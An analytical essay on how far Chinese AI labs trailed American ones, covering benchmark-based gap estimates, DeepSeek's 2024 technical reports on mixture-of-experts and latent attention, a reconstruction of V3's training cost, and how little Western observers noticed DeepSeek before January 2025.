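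Yi-34B, which 01.AI released in November 2023, scores 117.3, about the same as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT a year earlier, and 8.5 points below GPT-4. The industry insiders who told The New York Times in February 2024 that China was at least a year behind were therefore about right, while Xiao's estimate of two to three years and Joe Tsai's of two years were too high.

Eric Schmidt repeated "two or three years" on television on 7 May 2024, the day Epoch gives for V2's release. The backward-looking gap was then about 14 months, so he was off by a factor of about two. If he meant the time China would need to catch up, he was off by much more. OpenAI released GPT-4o six days later, and Chinese labs matched it in four months on Epoch's index, or seven and a half on the four tests that Cloutier and colleagues used. During 2024 the estimate went from exaggerated to badly wrong.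 Lee's estimates of six to nine months in September and five months in October were much closer.

These numbers were not available at the time. GPT-5, one of the two models that set Epoch's scale, came out in August 2025, and Stanford published its comparison for 2024 after Nvidia's shares fell. Observers at the time did have Chatbot Arena, the test results that labs published with their models, and rankings of open models. Yi-34B had topped one of those rankings in November 2023.

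At the end of 2023, those leads of 17 to 32 points on three well-known tests would have supported the belief that China was far behind. Only someone who also checked release dates would have found that the gap was about one year. By October 2024, repeating Lee's comparison on Arena would have shown a gap of less than a year, at least for everyday questions.

### What test scores leave out

A model can score well on a test because its training text contained the questions. Developers can also train it on tasks that closely resemble a popular test, which raises its score more than it improves its performance on other tasks. Both make a lab look closer to the frontier than it is, and both can happen at American labs too.

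The clearest evidence on Chinese models comes from April 2026, when the US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro. V4 was about as good as American models released two months earlier on the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report. On CAISI's tests, which were fixed before it saw any results, V4 was level with GPT-5, then eight months old.

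The difference came largely from tests that DeepSeek had not reported. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, V4 scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, V4 scored 44% and Opus 60%. On a set of abstract puzzles with restricted access, V4 scored 46% and Opus 63%. Leaked questions would produce this pattern, but it does not prove a leak, because PortBench involves rewriting whole programs in another language and V4 may simply be worse at long tasks. Cloutier and colleagues ran most of their tests of V3 themselves, which removes the risk that a lab reported its scores generously, but the questions were public.

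People who use the models also notice differences that test scores don't reflect. Cloutier and colleagues write that Kimi K3, which the Chinese lab Moonshot released in July 2026, may beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on their own tests, but that SemiAnalysis still prefers Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to the software around the model, but largely to benchmarks being a poor substitute for real tasks.

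Comparing release dates can also understate the American lead. Tang Jie, a founder of the Chinese lab Zhipu, has pointed out that American labs keep stronger models unreleased. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Adding the 420 days between the releases of GPT-4 and V2 gives a gap of 21 months, close to the two years that Tsai gave. This slightly overstates the gap, since V2 must also have existed for some time before its release. Still, anyone judging American labs by what they could do, rather than what they sold, had better grounds for saying "two years" than the public scores suggest.

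Such delays have continued. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that about 114 days passed between the end of Mythos Preview's training and the release of Fable, the related model that the public could use. Safety testing accounts for some of this time.

### The gap in 2025 and 2026

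Chinese labs did not close the gap after R1. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that no Chinese model had passed o3, which OpenAI had released in April. Measurements from 2026 vary more. Several of them compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, since most leading Chinese models are open and the leading American models are closed.

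In May, CAISI published its result for V4, and Epoch AI published an average for open-weight models. In July, CAISI (2026) assessed GLM-5.2, a model from Zhipu, now called Z.ai. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested the same model on cybersecurity tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings, adds a September test in which models reasoned about photographs of furniture assembly and an October measurement of GLM-5.3 on cybersecurity.

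| Date in 2026 | Measured by | Model and tests | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects | 8 |
| May | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January, Epoch's index | 4 |
| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2, all subjects | 6 |
| July | UK AISI | GLM-5.2, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
| July | scaling01 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| July | scaling01 | Kimi K3, estimated score on Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
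| September | Epoch AI | Open-weight models, photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 |
| October | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |

Headlines shifted with these results. In May, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported CAISI's finding on V4. In July, after Kimi K3 came out, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Those estimates were at most half the gap Schmidt had given two years earlier.

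The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. By scaling01's count, short programming problems and tasks in which a model works as an agent make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 is strong at programming. Epoch's index includes FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which K3 still trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed K3 significantly below the newest frontier models in cybersecurity. The one-to-two-month figure is therefore accurate for only some kinds of work.

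Whether the gap is growing also depends on whether it is measured in months or points. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, summarised CAISI's May result as a gap that widens over time, although CAISI itself described the usual American lead as roughly eight months. Both can be true if American models are improving faster than before, because a Chinese lab that stays the same number of months behind falls further behind in points. Epoch's figures suggest that American progress has sped up, since the four-month lag it found in 2026 was worth 8 points, or two points a month, about twice the rate Ho and colleagues had found. On cybersecurity, by contrast, UK AISI found that the lag had narrowed from between six and ten months.

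Cloutier and colleagues think the gap widens and narrows in cycles. An American lab pulls ahead with a new kind of model, then other labs work out how it was made and catch up. Open models caught up with o1-preview after eight and a half months, when DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025. It took 4.8 months for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 to catch up with Opus 4.5, which the analysts treat as the start of reliable AI agents. If they are right, the gap will widen again with the next new kind of model, even if other labs catch up faster each time.

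Scaling01 expects something similar from much larger models that American labs are preparing. In its extrapolation of both countries' trends, Chinese models overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on Epoch's.

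## What DeepSeek had already published before V3

Between January and August 2024, DeepSeek published technical reports on a general model, two generations of programming models, a new form of mixture of experts, a mathematics model, V2, and one of the company's computer clusters. All were free to download. V3 took its two main design features from V2, and DeepSeek had published enough figures on V2 for readers to estimate the cost of training a larger model of the same kind.

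### DeepSeek LLM and DeepSeek-Coder

The report on DeepSeek LLM came out in January 2024, a little over a month after the model. According to *The DeepSeek Series*, a technical overview on the website of the software engineer Martin Fowler, DeepSeek trained versions with 7 billion and 67 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. The larger one beat Meta's Llama 2 70B in mathematics and programming. The team also worked out scaling laws, formulas that use small training runs to predict the results of a larger one. With reliable formulas of this kind, a lab can reject a bad idea after a small experiment.

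The plans in the report were more ambitious than this Llama-like model suggested. *The state of open-source LLMs as of summer 2024* (2024), a long post on the discussion forum The Motte, quotes them. DeepSeek promised reports on programming models and mixtures of experts "soon" and said it was building a larger and better dataset for its next version. It also said, a year before R1, that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, had improved complex reasoning in its first experiments. The forum writer judged that DeepSeek had done everything on the list by the summer.

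*DeepSeek-Coder* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), the promised report on programming, followed within weeks. It described models of 1.3 to 33 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained from scratch on 2 trillion tokens, and reported that they beat GPT-3.5 on programming tests. The forum writer thought that test questions had leaked into the training text. But the models also roughly matched GPT-3.5 on newer programming tests that outsiders had designed privately, so a leak can't explain the whole result.

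### How DeepSeekMoE works

A large language model is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which relates each token to earlier ones, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward network with several of the same size or smaller, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

The router holds one list of numbers for each expert, and each token also arrives as a list of numbers. For each expert, the router multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, so similar lists give a high total. It turns the totals into scores that add up to 1 and picks the experts with the highest scores. Those experts process the token, and the layer adds up their results, weighted by score.

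Mixture-of-experts models at the time often had 8 or 16 experts and used one or two for each token. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) described two faults in this design. With so few experts, each must learn to handle very different kinds of text. And since almost every token needs some common knowledge, several experts learn the same things, which wastes parameters.

DeepSeek's first change was to cut each expert into smaller ones and use more of them at a time. Suppose a layer has 16 experts and the router picks two for each token, which gives 120 possible pairs. If DeepSeek cuts every expert into four, the router picks eight out of 64, and the layer does the same amount of arithmetic. The number of possible combinations rises to 4,426,165,368, so the router can match experts to tokens far more precisely.

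The second change was to set aside one or more shared experts that process every token, whatever the router decides. They can learn the common knowledge once, which leaves the other experts free to specialise. To keep the computation constant, the router picks correspondingly fewer of the others. If u is the token's list of numbers, FFN_i is expert i and s_i is its score, the layer computes

output = u + Σ FFN_i(u) [shared experts] + Σ s_i × FFN_i(u) [chosen experts]

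Dai and colleagues tested this on models with 2 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, and measured each model's error in predicting held-out text. Their model's error was 1.808. GShard, an earlier design from Google, had an error of 1.867 with the same number of total and active parameters, and needed experts one and a half times as large to reach 1.808. A model that used the equivalent of all 16 original experts for every token was only slightly better, at 1.806, and required almost six times the computation. When the researchers switched off the shared expert and let the router pick an extra one instead, the error rose to 2.414, so the shared expert had learned something that the others had not.

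The advantage held at larger sizes. A version with 16 billion parameters had two shared experts and 64 others in most layers, and the router picked six of the others. It roughly matched DeepSeek's 7B model, which was trained on the same 2 trillion tokens, while using 40% of the computation. It did worse on multiple-choice exams, scoring 45.0 on MMLU against the 7B model's 48.2. In a preliminary trial, a version with 145 billion parameters performed about as well as the 67B model with 28.5% of the computation.

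DeepSeekMoE, by Dai and colleagues, was new work that started from the designs of American labs. It credited an early form of the shared expert to a 2022 paper by Rajbhandari and colleagues. But it also included controlled comparisons at several model sizes, which a company that only fine-tuned Llama would not have needed.

### DeepSeekMath

In February 2024, *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang et al., 2024) showed how much DeepSeek could gain from better data. The researchers collected mathematical text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They trained a simple classifier on 500,000 pages from an existing mathematical collection and 500,000 ordinary pages, then used it to search the archive. Where the classifier had picked out more than a tenth of a website's pages, they marked the mathematical parts of the site by hand, added the pages it had missed to the examples and trained it again.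 They repeated this until the fourth round, when almost 98% of the pages were ones they already had. The final collection had 35.5 million pages and 120 billion tokens.

DeepSeek continued training a model with 7 billion parameters on this text, and it scored 36.2% on the competition problems in MATH. Google's Minerva, with 540 billion parameters, had scored 33.6%. DeepSeek then trained the small model on worked solutions, followed by GRPO, the reinforcement learning method it later used for R1. This raised the score to 51.7%, which the researchers described as approaching GPT-4.

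According to *The state of open-source LLMs as of summer 2024*, a team that built on DeepSeekMath won the first progress prize in the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a public contest, by solving 29 of 50 unseen problems. The next three teams used the same model. DeepSeekMath, a 7B model, was still no general rival to GPT-4, but this outside evidence made it hard to dismiss DeepSeek's mathematics scores as a product of leaked questions.

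### V2 and multi-head latent attention

DeepSeek released V2 in early May. It has 236 billion parameters and uses 21 billion of them for each token. Its layers follow the DeepSeekMoE pattern, with two shared experts and 160 others, from which the router picks six.

Having many experts creates a memory problem because any of them may be needed for the next token. All 236 billion weights therefore have to stay in the chips' memory, which leaves less room for users' conversations. In April 2024 other researchers, quoted in the same forum post, found that models with only four or eight experts were more efficient to run for this reason. But to do as well as models with more experts, those models needed 2.4 to 4.3 times as much training, which the researchers called impractical. DeepSeek instead reduced the amount of memory each conversation takes up.

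What a model must remember about a conversation is mostly its key-value cache. For every token, each attention head (one of many copies of the attention step that run side by side) computes three lists of numbers:

- a query, which stands for what the token is looking for in the earlier text
- a key, which the queries of later tokens are compared with
- a value, which is the information a later token receives if its query matches the key

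To write the next token, the model compares the newest query with every earlier key and mixes the earlier values according to how well their keys match. Old keys and values don't change, so the software stores them rather than recomputing them. The store grows with every token, and the chip has to read all of it to write each new token. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) explain that reading the store usually limits a model's speed more than the arithmetic does.

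The size of the cache follows from the design. With n heads, d numbers in each key or value, and L layers, standard attention stores

2 × n × d × L numbers per token.

V2 has 60 layers, each with 128 attention heads and 128 numbers per head. At two bytes per number, standard attention would use 3.9 megabytes of memory per token, or about 500 gigabytes for a text of 128,000 tokens, the longest V2 accepts. That would have filled most of the 640 gigabytes of memory in a server with eight H800s.

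Other labs had already reduced the cache by letting several heads share the same keys and values. Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025) note in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* that this sharing makes models somewhat worse, and explain how multi-head latent attention (MLA) avoids it. The model multiplies each token's numbers by a matrix that compresses them into one short list, the latent vector. The software stores only that list. Two further matrices can expand it into full keys and values for all the heads. The model learns all three matrices in training, which determines what information the compression leaves out.

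Expanding the list for every earlier token at every step would cost a lot of arithmetic, but there is a way around it. The model compares a query q with a key by multiplying them. If the key is the expansion matrix W times the latent vector c, then

q · (W c) = (Wᵀ q) · c

so the model can transform the one new query instead of thousands of old keys and compare it with the compressed lists directly. A similar rearrangement takes care of the values.

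This shortcut conflicts with the way V2 tracks word order. Like most models, V2 marks a token's position by rotating its queries and keys, and a rotation between the two matrices would prevent them from being merged. DeepSeek therefore gave each token a second, very short key that carries only its position and that all the heads share. In each layer, V2 stores 512 numbers for the latent vector and 64 for the position key, a total of 576 instead of 32,768. This reduces the cache to 69 kilobytes per token, or about 9 gigabytes for the long document.

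That is a reduction of 98%, yet DeepSeek reported 93.3%. The company did not say exactly how it arrived at its figure, according to the notes for *How DeepSeek Rewrote the Transformer [MLA]*, a video about the method. A comparison with the older 67B model reproduces it. That model has 95 layers, each with eight sets of keys and values shared among its heads, so its cache takes up 389 kilobytes per token. V2's cache takes up 26 kilobytes, or 93.3% less, if the software also rounds each number to 6 bits. So the published figure understates the saving over standard attention with V2's 128 heads, and part of the reported reduction comes from rounding, which any lab could have done. The interview that ChinaTalk translated gives a figure of 5 to 13% of standard attention's memory, which fits models with fewer heads.

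DeepSeek also reported that MLA worked better than standard attention, which Wang and Kantarcioglu find surprising because a compressed list holds less information. They suspect that the separate position key helps, but DeepSeek published no experiment that tests that key alone. MLA is still in use, and Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models are built, considers it harder to implement and run than sharing keys but often better for large models and long texts.

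### V2's prices and the price war of May 2024

A small cache lets one server handle many conversations at once, and V2's low price reflected this. DeepSeek charged 1 yuan per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens, about 14 and 28 US cents. According to ChinaTalk's translation, this made V2 about one-seventieth as expensive to run as GPT-4 Turbo and one-seventh as expensive as Llama 3 70B.

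DeepSeek's low price could have meant that it was selling at a loss. SemiAnalysis checked this in *OpenAI Is Doomed?*, published the day after V2, using DeepSeek's claim that a server with eight H800s could generate more than 50,000 tokens a second. At that speed, a server would produce 180 million tokens an hour, worth $50.40 at DeepSeek's price, and it cost about $15 an hour in China. DeepSeek would keep 70% of its revenue after paying for a fully loaded server, and would break even at 30% load. Liang Wenfeng told his interviewer in July that the price left a small profit, so the real load was probably well below full, or DeepSeek had other costs. Outsiders could download the model but had trouble confirming its speed, because DeepSeek had not released the software it used to run V2.

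Competitors cut their prices within days. Liang said that Zhipu was first, but only with an entry-level model, and that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was the first to lower the price of its main model to DeepSeek's level. Fortune (2024) put the price of that model, Doubao, at 0.0008 yuan per thousand tokens. Mo and Baptista's *Chinese tech giants slash prices of language models* (Reuters) reported that Alibaba then cut the price of its Qwen-Long by 97%. Four hours later Baidu made two of its models free, according to KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*.

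| Date in May 2024 | Company | Model | Yuan per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | DeepSeek | V2 | 1 for input, 2 for output |
| 15 May | ByteDance | Doubao | 0.8 |
| 21 May | Alibaba | Qwen-Long | 0.5, down from 20 |
| 21 May | Baidu | Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite | Free |

These cuts are weak evidence of how efficient the other companies were. Liang believed their costs were much higher than DeepSeek's and that they were selling at a loss, as Chinese internet companies had often done to win users. He said the reaction had surprised him. The price war was still the most visible sign to observers abroad that something had changed in China. Reuters and Fortune covered it in English eight months before Nvidia's shares fell.

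### Coder-V2 and the Fire-Flyer cluster

In June 2024, DeepSeek showed that further training could improve V2. In *DeepSeek-Coder-V2*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024) took a copy of V2 from partway through its training, after 4.2 trillion tokens, and trained it on 6 trillion more. The new text was 60% program code, 10% mathematics and 30% ordinary language. The resulting model scored close to GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released a month earlier.

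| Test | Coder-V2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, short programming tasks in Python | 90.2% | 91.0% |
| The same tasks in Java | 82.3% | 80.4% |
| The same tasks in C++ | 84.8% | 87.0% |
| MATH | 75.7% | 76.6% |

DeepSeek ran these tests itself, and HumanEval and MATH were old and public by then. Coder-V2 had caught up with the frontier in code and mathematics, the two subjects that are easiest to check automatically, but its report gave no reason to expect the same in others. In general language it was only about as good as V2. It was still useful evidence that V2's architecture could absorb more training, because it had been trained on 10.2 trillion tokens in total. Zhu and colleagues also reported that training had become unstable, with sudden jumps in the size of the weight updates. They blamed the method they had used for normalisation, which keeps numbers within a workable range,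 and went back to the conventional one.

*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), the last of these reports, described the cluster of 10,000 A100s that High-Flyer had built in 2021. High-Flyer bought the cheaper version of the A100, which plugs into an ordinary server slot, instead of Nvidia's ready-made DGX servers. Each chip did about 83% as much arithmetic as one in a DGX, and each server cost 60% as much. The cluster needed only 122 network switches, while Nvidia's layout for 10,000 chips would have needed 1,320. It cost about half as much as the Nvidia version and used 40% less energy.

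Each of the cheaper servers had a single network connection, compared with nine in a DGX, so the engineers wrote their own programs to combine results across thousands of chips while the chips kept calculating. This experience mattered later, because the H800 also had slower links than the chip it replaced. An and colleagues end with a design for their next cluster, intended for training mixtures of experts, with more network connections per server and several parallel networks. Zhao and colleagues describe a network of that kind in their account of V3's hardware.

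### Estimating V3's cost from V2's

DeepSeek reported that V2 took 172,800 H800 GPU-hours per trillion tokens of training, 42.5% fewer than the 300,600 for the 67B model. V2 trained on 8.1 trillion tokens, so the run took 1.4 million GPU-hours. SemiAnalysis priced eight H800s at $15 an hour, or just under $2 per chip. At $2, V2's final training run cost $2.8 million. The writer on The Motte had guessed 2.5 million.

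Training time grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens and to the number of parameters active for each. For a later model of the same design with N billion active parameters and D trillion tokens, that gives

GPU-hours ≈ 172,800 × (N / 21) × D

DeepSeek announced in December that V3 had 37 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The table compares the estimate for a model of that size with what DeepSeek reported for V3's pretraining.

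| | V2 | Estimate for V3's size | V3 as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 21 billion | 37 billion | 37 billion |
| Training tokens | 8.1 trillion | 14.8 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| GPU-hours per trillion tokens | 172,800 | 304,000 | 180,000 |
| GPU-hours in total | 1.4 million | 4.5 million | 2.66 million |
| Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | $2.8 million | $9.0 million | $5.3 million |

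The estimate is 1.7 times too high. A slightly better one uses the number of operations each model performs per token, which Zhao and colleagues put at 155 billion for V2 and 250 billion for V3. It gives 4.1 million GPU-hours and $8.2 million, but they published the operation counts only in 2025. Either way, someone who knew V2's costs and V3's size would have expected the final run to cost eight or nine million dollars. At the same price per GPU-hour, Llama 3.1 405B's 30.84 million GPU-hours would cost $62 million. The figure that startled investors in January was therefore lower than V2 implied, but much closer to that estimate than to Llama's.

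A reader in the autumn of 2024 didn't know V3's size but could still have used the formula to estimate an upper limit on its cost. SemiAnalysis had written in May that V2 took one-twentieth as much computing as GPT-4. A model with V2's design and as much computing as GPT-4 would have taken about 28 million GPU-hours, or $56 million. Any successor DeepSeek was likely to attempt would have cost less, and one with five times V2's computing would have cost $14 million.

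V2's figures also showed room for improvement. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, each chip was doing about 200 trillion useful operations a second, a fifth of an H800's maximum in 16-bit arithmetic, compared with about 370 trillion for the 67B model. Much of the difference probably comes from the router, because chips sit idle while tokens travel between them to reach their experts. V2 used less than a third as many parameters per token as the 67B model but still took more than half the time. If DeepSeek's engineers could shorten the waiting, the next model would need less chip time than the formula suggests. They shortened it for V3 and also switched most of the arithmetic from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which is why V3 needed hardly more time per trillion tokens than V2.

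### What the reports left open

DeepSeek gave no size or date for V3. Its models were getting larger, from a trial with 145 billion parameters in January 2024 to a model with 236 billion in May, but a reader could just as reasonably have expected the next one in mid-2025.

The company didn't disclose how many chips it had either. The Fire-Flyer paper covered the 10,000 A100s, and Dai and colleagues had mentioned in January that they used both A100 and H800 clusters, without giving the number of H800s. The known chips would probably have been enough to train a model like V3, without any undisclosed ones. An H800 does the work of three or four of High-Flyer's A100s, so 4.5 million H800 hours would have occupied the whole A100 cluster for roughly two to three months. A mixture-of-experts model would have taken longer because of the cluster's limited network bandwidth.

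It was harder to judge whether the design would keep its advantage in a larger model. The advantage had held at 2, 16, 145 and 236 billion parameters, and V3 would be less than three times as large as V2. But the 145B trial was preliminary, Coder-V2 had been unstable, and spreading experts over more servers increases the traffic between those servers. An engineer could reasonably have expected a larger model to lose some of V2's efficiency.

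The published GPU-hours also covered only the final run. Liang said a team had spent months getting MLA to work, and SemiAnalysis later pointed out that this work had used many GPU-hours too. Readers could not estimate from the V2 figures how much compute had gone into such experiments or into ideas that failed.

No one could have calculated how good V3 would be from DeepSeek's earlier publications, because scaling laws predict how well a model guesses the next token, which translates only loosely into test scores. V2 was about as good as the original GPT-4, and Coder-V2 was close to GPT-4o in programming and mathematics. A reader might have guessed that a model trained with three times as much computation as V2 would come close to GPT-4o in other subjects too, but could not have confirmed it until V3 came out in December.

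## Who read DeepSeek's reports in 2024 and who did not

After Nvidia's shares fell, some commentators argued that DeepSeek's abilities had been an open secret. Angelo Calvello, an investment consultant, wrote in Institutional Investor that R1 "should not have caught anybody off guard", because DeepSeek had put more than ten papers online before R1 and had been announcing its research on X since October 2023. DeepSeek's work was public, but it is much harder to establish how many people in the West had read it.

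### Western readers before V3

SemiAnalysis wrote about V2 the day after its release in May 2024. Its analysts reported that V2 beat other open models with a fifth of the computing Meta had used for Llama 3 70B. "They did not copy what Western firms did", the analysts wrote, pointing to new work on mixture of experts, attention and how a model tracks word order. They concluded that Chinese companies were now competitive. But the coverage of V2 took up only a few paragraphs of an article about OpenAI's rivals, most of them American, and the main headline mentioned neither China nor DeepSeek.

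A week later, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, covered V2 in issue 372 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2024). He explained multi-head latent attention and DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design, and called V2 "a really good model". He expected Chinese AI models to become as familiar as Chinese electric cars and drones. He wrote that the V2 paper showed China had many teams capable of invention despite the limits on its chips.

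The general press followed in June. The Financial Times published a profile headlined "The Chinese quant fund-turned-AI pioneer" on 9 June, according to the references on the *High Flyer* page of Kris Yotam's wiki. At about that time, Andrew Carr, a former OpenAI employee who was by then chief scientist at the animation start-up Cartwheel, told the newspaper that V2's architecture was "very unique". Later that month, the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote that Coder-V2 had impressed much of the global tech community. Calvello quotes both, along with a Reddit user who had been using DeepSeek's programming models almost since they came out.

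The most detailed account by an amateur was *The state of open-source LLMs as of summer 2024*, the forum post on The Motte. It called DeepSeek the only group that was both pursuing frontier abilities and teaching others how to do so, and said that "scientists and a few crackpots on Twitter" followed the lab while everyone else ignored it. An admirer may exaggerate a lab's obscurity, but the post was written before V3 and R1 came out, which makes it better evidence than recollections from 2025.

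Liang Wenfeng's July interview reached few English-language readers until ChinaTalk published its translation on 27 November. By late January 2025 that post had 275 likes, while ChinaTalk's next two posts on DeepSeek, from 9 December and 12 January, had 42 and 51. Some of the 275 likes probably came from people who found the translation in January, so the lower numbers may be a better guide to interest at the time.

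### A specialist survey that left DeepSeek out

Some people who followed Chinese AI for a living overlooked DeepSeek. On 27 June 2024, seven weeks after V2, the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American think tank, published *China's Generative AI Ecosystem in 2024* (Triolo and Schaefer, 2024). This long survey drew on extensive discussions with Chinese AI companies. It named seven start-ups at the centre of the field, including Zhipu, Moonshot and Model Best, but its text never mentions DeepSeek.

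DeepSeek was relevant to at least two of their subjects. They named Alibaba and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence as examples of the few Chinese organisations that released open models, and saw no clear Chinese counterpart to Meta. They also described the price war of May 2024 at some length and attributed it to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, although DeepSeek had started it.

Triolo and Schaefer wrote that by some measures Baidu's and Zhipu's best models had already reached the level of GPT-4. But they focused mostly on investment, business customers and regulation, which made DeepSeek easy to miss. It had raised no venture capital, had no large technology company as a shareholder and was making little effort to sell to businesses.

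Official records would not have helped much. Chinese companies must register public-facing AI tools with the internet regulator, and Schaefer's consultancy, Trivium China, later analysed the register in *Seeking the next DeepSeek*. By April 2025 it had 3,739 entries, including 66 from Alibaba and its affiliates, 37 from the games company NetEase and three from DeepSeek. Trivium China acknowledged that DeepSeek's rise had exposed a lack of understanding among investors, policymakers and technology analysts outside China.

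### Measures of attention

Nobody seems to have published a count of Western press mentions of DeepSeek, or of citations of its papers, that separates 2024 from January 2025. The closest substitute is a study of online references to research. In *Mapping online attention to DeepSeek*, Wendt, Silva and colleagues (2026) searched the Altmetric database on 11 February 2025 for publications with "deepseek" in the title, author name or journal name. They found 45 publications, with 5,237 mentions on social media, news sites and similar sources. Mentions began in January 2024 and continued during the year, but became frequent only in January 2025.

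This supports the idea that few people were paying attention, but it exaggerates the contrast. Twenty of the 45 publications were articles on The Conversation, a news and commentary site, and four were in Nature. Together these account for 43% of the mentions, and at least some were journalism about the January events. Wendt and colleagues also show the monthly totals only in a chart, so the share from 2024 is uncertain. The V3 report had the highest attention score of any item, and 165 news outlets had cited it, compared with 98 for the R1 report. Most of those 165 outlets probably found the V3 report weeks after its release.

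In *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026) used lists of recommended accounts to identify members of 17 communities on the social network. They then searched those members' posts from 1 January to 1 March 2025 for DeepSeek's name. After R1 came out on 20 January, mentions rose slightly in four groups (AI research, general AI, computer science, and engineering). Mentions in groups further from the subject stayed largely flat until 27 January.

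The researchers also measured how sharply each group reacted on 27 January. They took people who had not yet posted about DeepSeek and followed nobody who was currently posting about it, and compared their hourly chance of starting to post that day with their chance in a quiet period. The last column of the table shows how many times higher the chance was on 27 January.

| Group | Accounts | Share that posted about DeepSeek | Increase on 27 January |
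|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | 1,826 | 10.7% | 19 times |
| Computer science | 2,822 | 9.7% | 78 times |
| Engineering | 2,411 | 7.3% | 116 times |
| Political science | 3,060 | 4.0% | 110 times |
| Economics | 3,302 | 5.1% | 342 times |
| Sociology and anthropology | 2,486 | 2.7% | 505 times |
| Genetics and biotechnology | 2,460 | 2.0% | 76 times |

The increase was 18 times as large among economists as among AI researchers, as one would expect if the researchers had already been discussing DeepSeek and the economists had not. The measure is rough, because geneticists and computer scientists have almost the same figure although far fewer geneticists posted at all. Bluesky is a small part of the internet, and the data start after V3's release, so they can't show whether AI researchers were discussing V2 the previous summer.

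Search data have a similar limit. Electronic Specifier's *DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT with 50x Google trends* reported that DeepSeek's worldwide score on Google Trends rose fiftyfold in the week to 27 January, reaching 100. Google always sets the peak at 100, so the score doesn't show how many searches there were, and the comparison covers only one week. Interest also varied greatly by country, with the United States scoring 6 on a scale where China scored 100.

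Downloads would be a better measure of developers' use, and Hugging Face has recorded them since June 2020. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which uses that record, attributes 9.6% of downloads to DeepSeek's account in a period ending in August 2025, which includes the months after R1. *The ATOM Report* (2026) puts Meta's Llama models first in cumulative downloads in the first quarter of 2025. Cumulative totals favour older models, but they suggest that Llama had been the usual choice for people who wanted an open model.

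*State of AI* (2026) measures actual use of models through OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Early in the data, which begin in November 2024, V3 and R1 together handled more than half of the text processed by open models. Neither model existed before 26 December, so this shows how quickly developers adopted them but is not evidence about V2.

The research firm Graphika found that Chinese diplomats, embassies and state media promoted DeepSeek's launch on X, Facebook and Instagram in the days before share prices fell in January 2025, according to Business Recorder's *Chinese state-linked accounts hyped DeepSeek AI launch ahead of US stock rout*. The difference in attention between 2024 and January 2025 therefore partly reflects publicity that DeepSeek's earlier models may not have received.

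### Explanations for the inattention

People doubted new Chinese models because earlier ones had been oversold, as with WuDao 2.0's parameter count and Baidu's prerecorded demonstration. The forum writer recalled that most observers had dismissed DeepSeek's first programming model as "yet another Chinese fraud" because of the leaked test questions, and that the few who noticed the DeepSeekMoE paper thought it a curiosity or nonsense. These are one person's impressions of how technical readers reacted at the time.

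Triolo and Schaefer warned more generally that companies could game benchmark scores, and called assessing models this way "an art, not a science". Doubts continued after V3's release. On 31 December 2024 a technology blog titled its summary of ChinaTalk's translation *Chinese AI Lab Deepseek Grinds Ahead…Allegedly* (ArnoldIT, 2024). Such distrust was reasonable, but it can't explain why sceptics didn't look further. V2's weights were free to download, its price was public, and a team using DeepSeekMath had won a prize for solving unseen problems.

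DeepSeek also lacked a popular app in the West, and a chatbot reaches far more people than a technical report. Triolo and Schaefer did write about MiniMax, whose chat app Talkie had 11.4 million monthly users in the United States. By 27 January DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's American store, just as the less technical groups on Bluesky began to post. But Nvidia's shares fell that same day and the press covered the story widely, so it is impossible to tell from the timing which of these events people were reacting to. R1-Lite-Preview had been available for free on DeepSeek's website since November, so a free product was not enough by itself to attract this attention.

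The Bluesky data support another explanation, which is that most people who read technical papers did not advise governments or manage money. Thorbecke's two columns also fit this explanation. In June she wrote that Coder-V2 had impressed much of the tech community, and in January, in a column republished by Advisor Perspectives, that DeepSeek's earlier models had been overlooked. Both can be true if programmers noticed the models and investors did not. Calvello believes that stock analysts study AI research closely, which would count against this explanation, but he offers no evidence that they had read DeepSeek's research.

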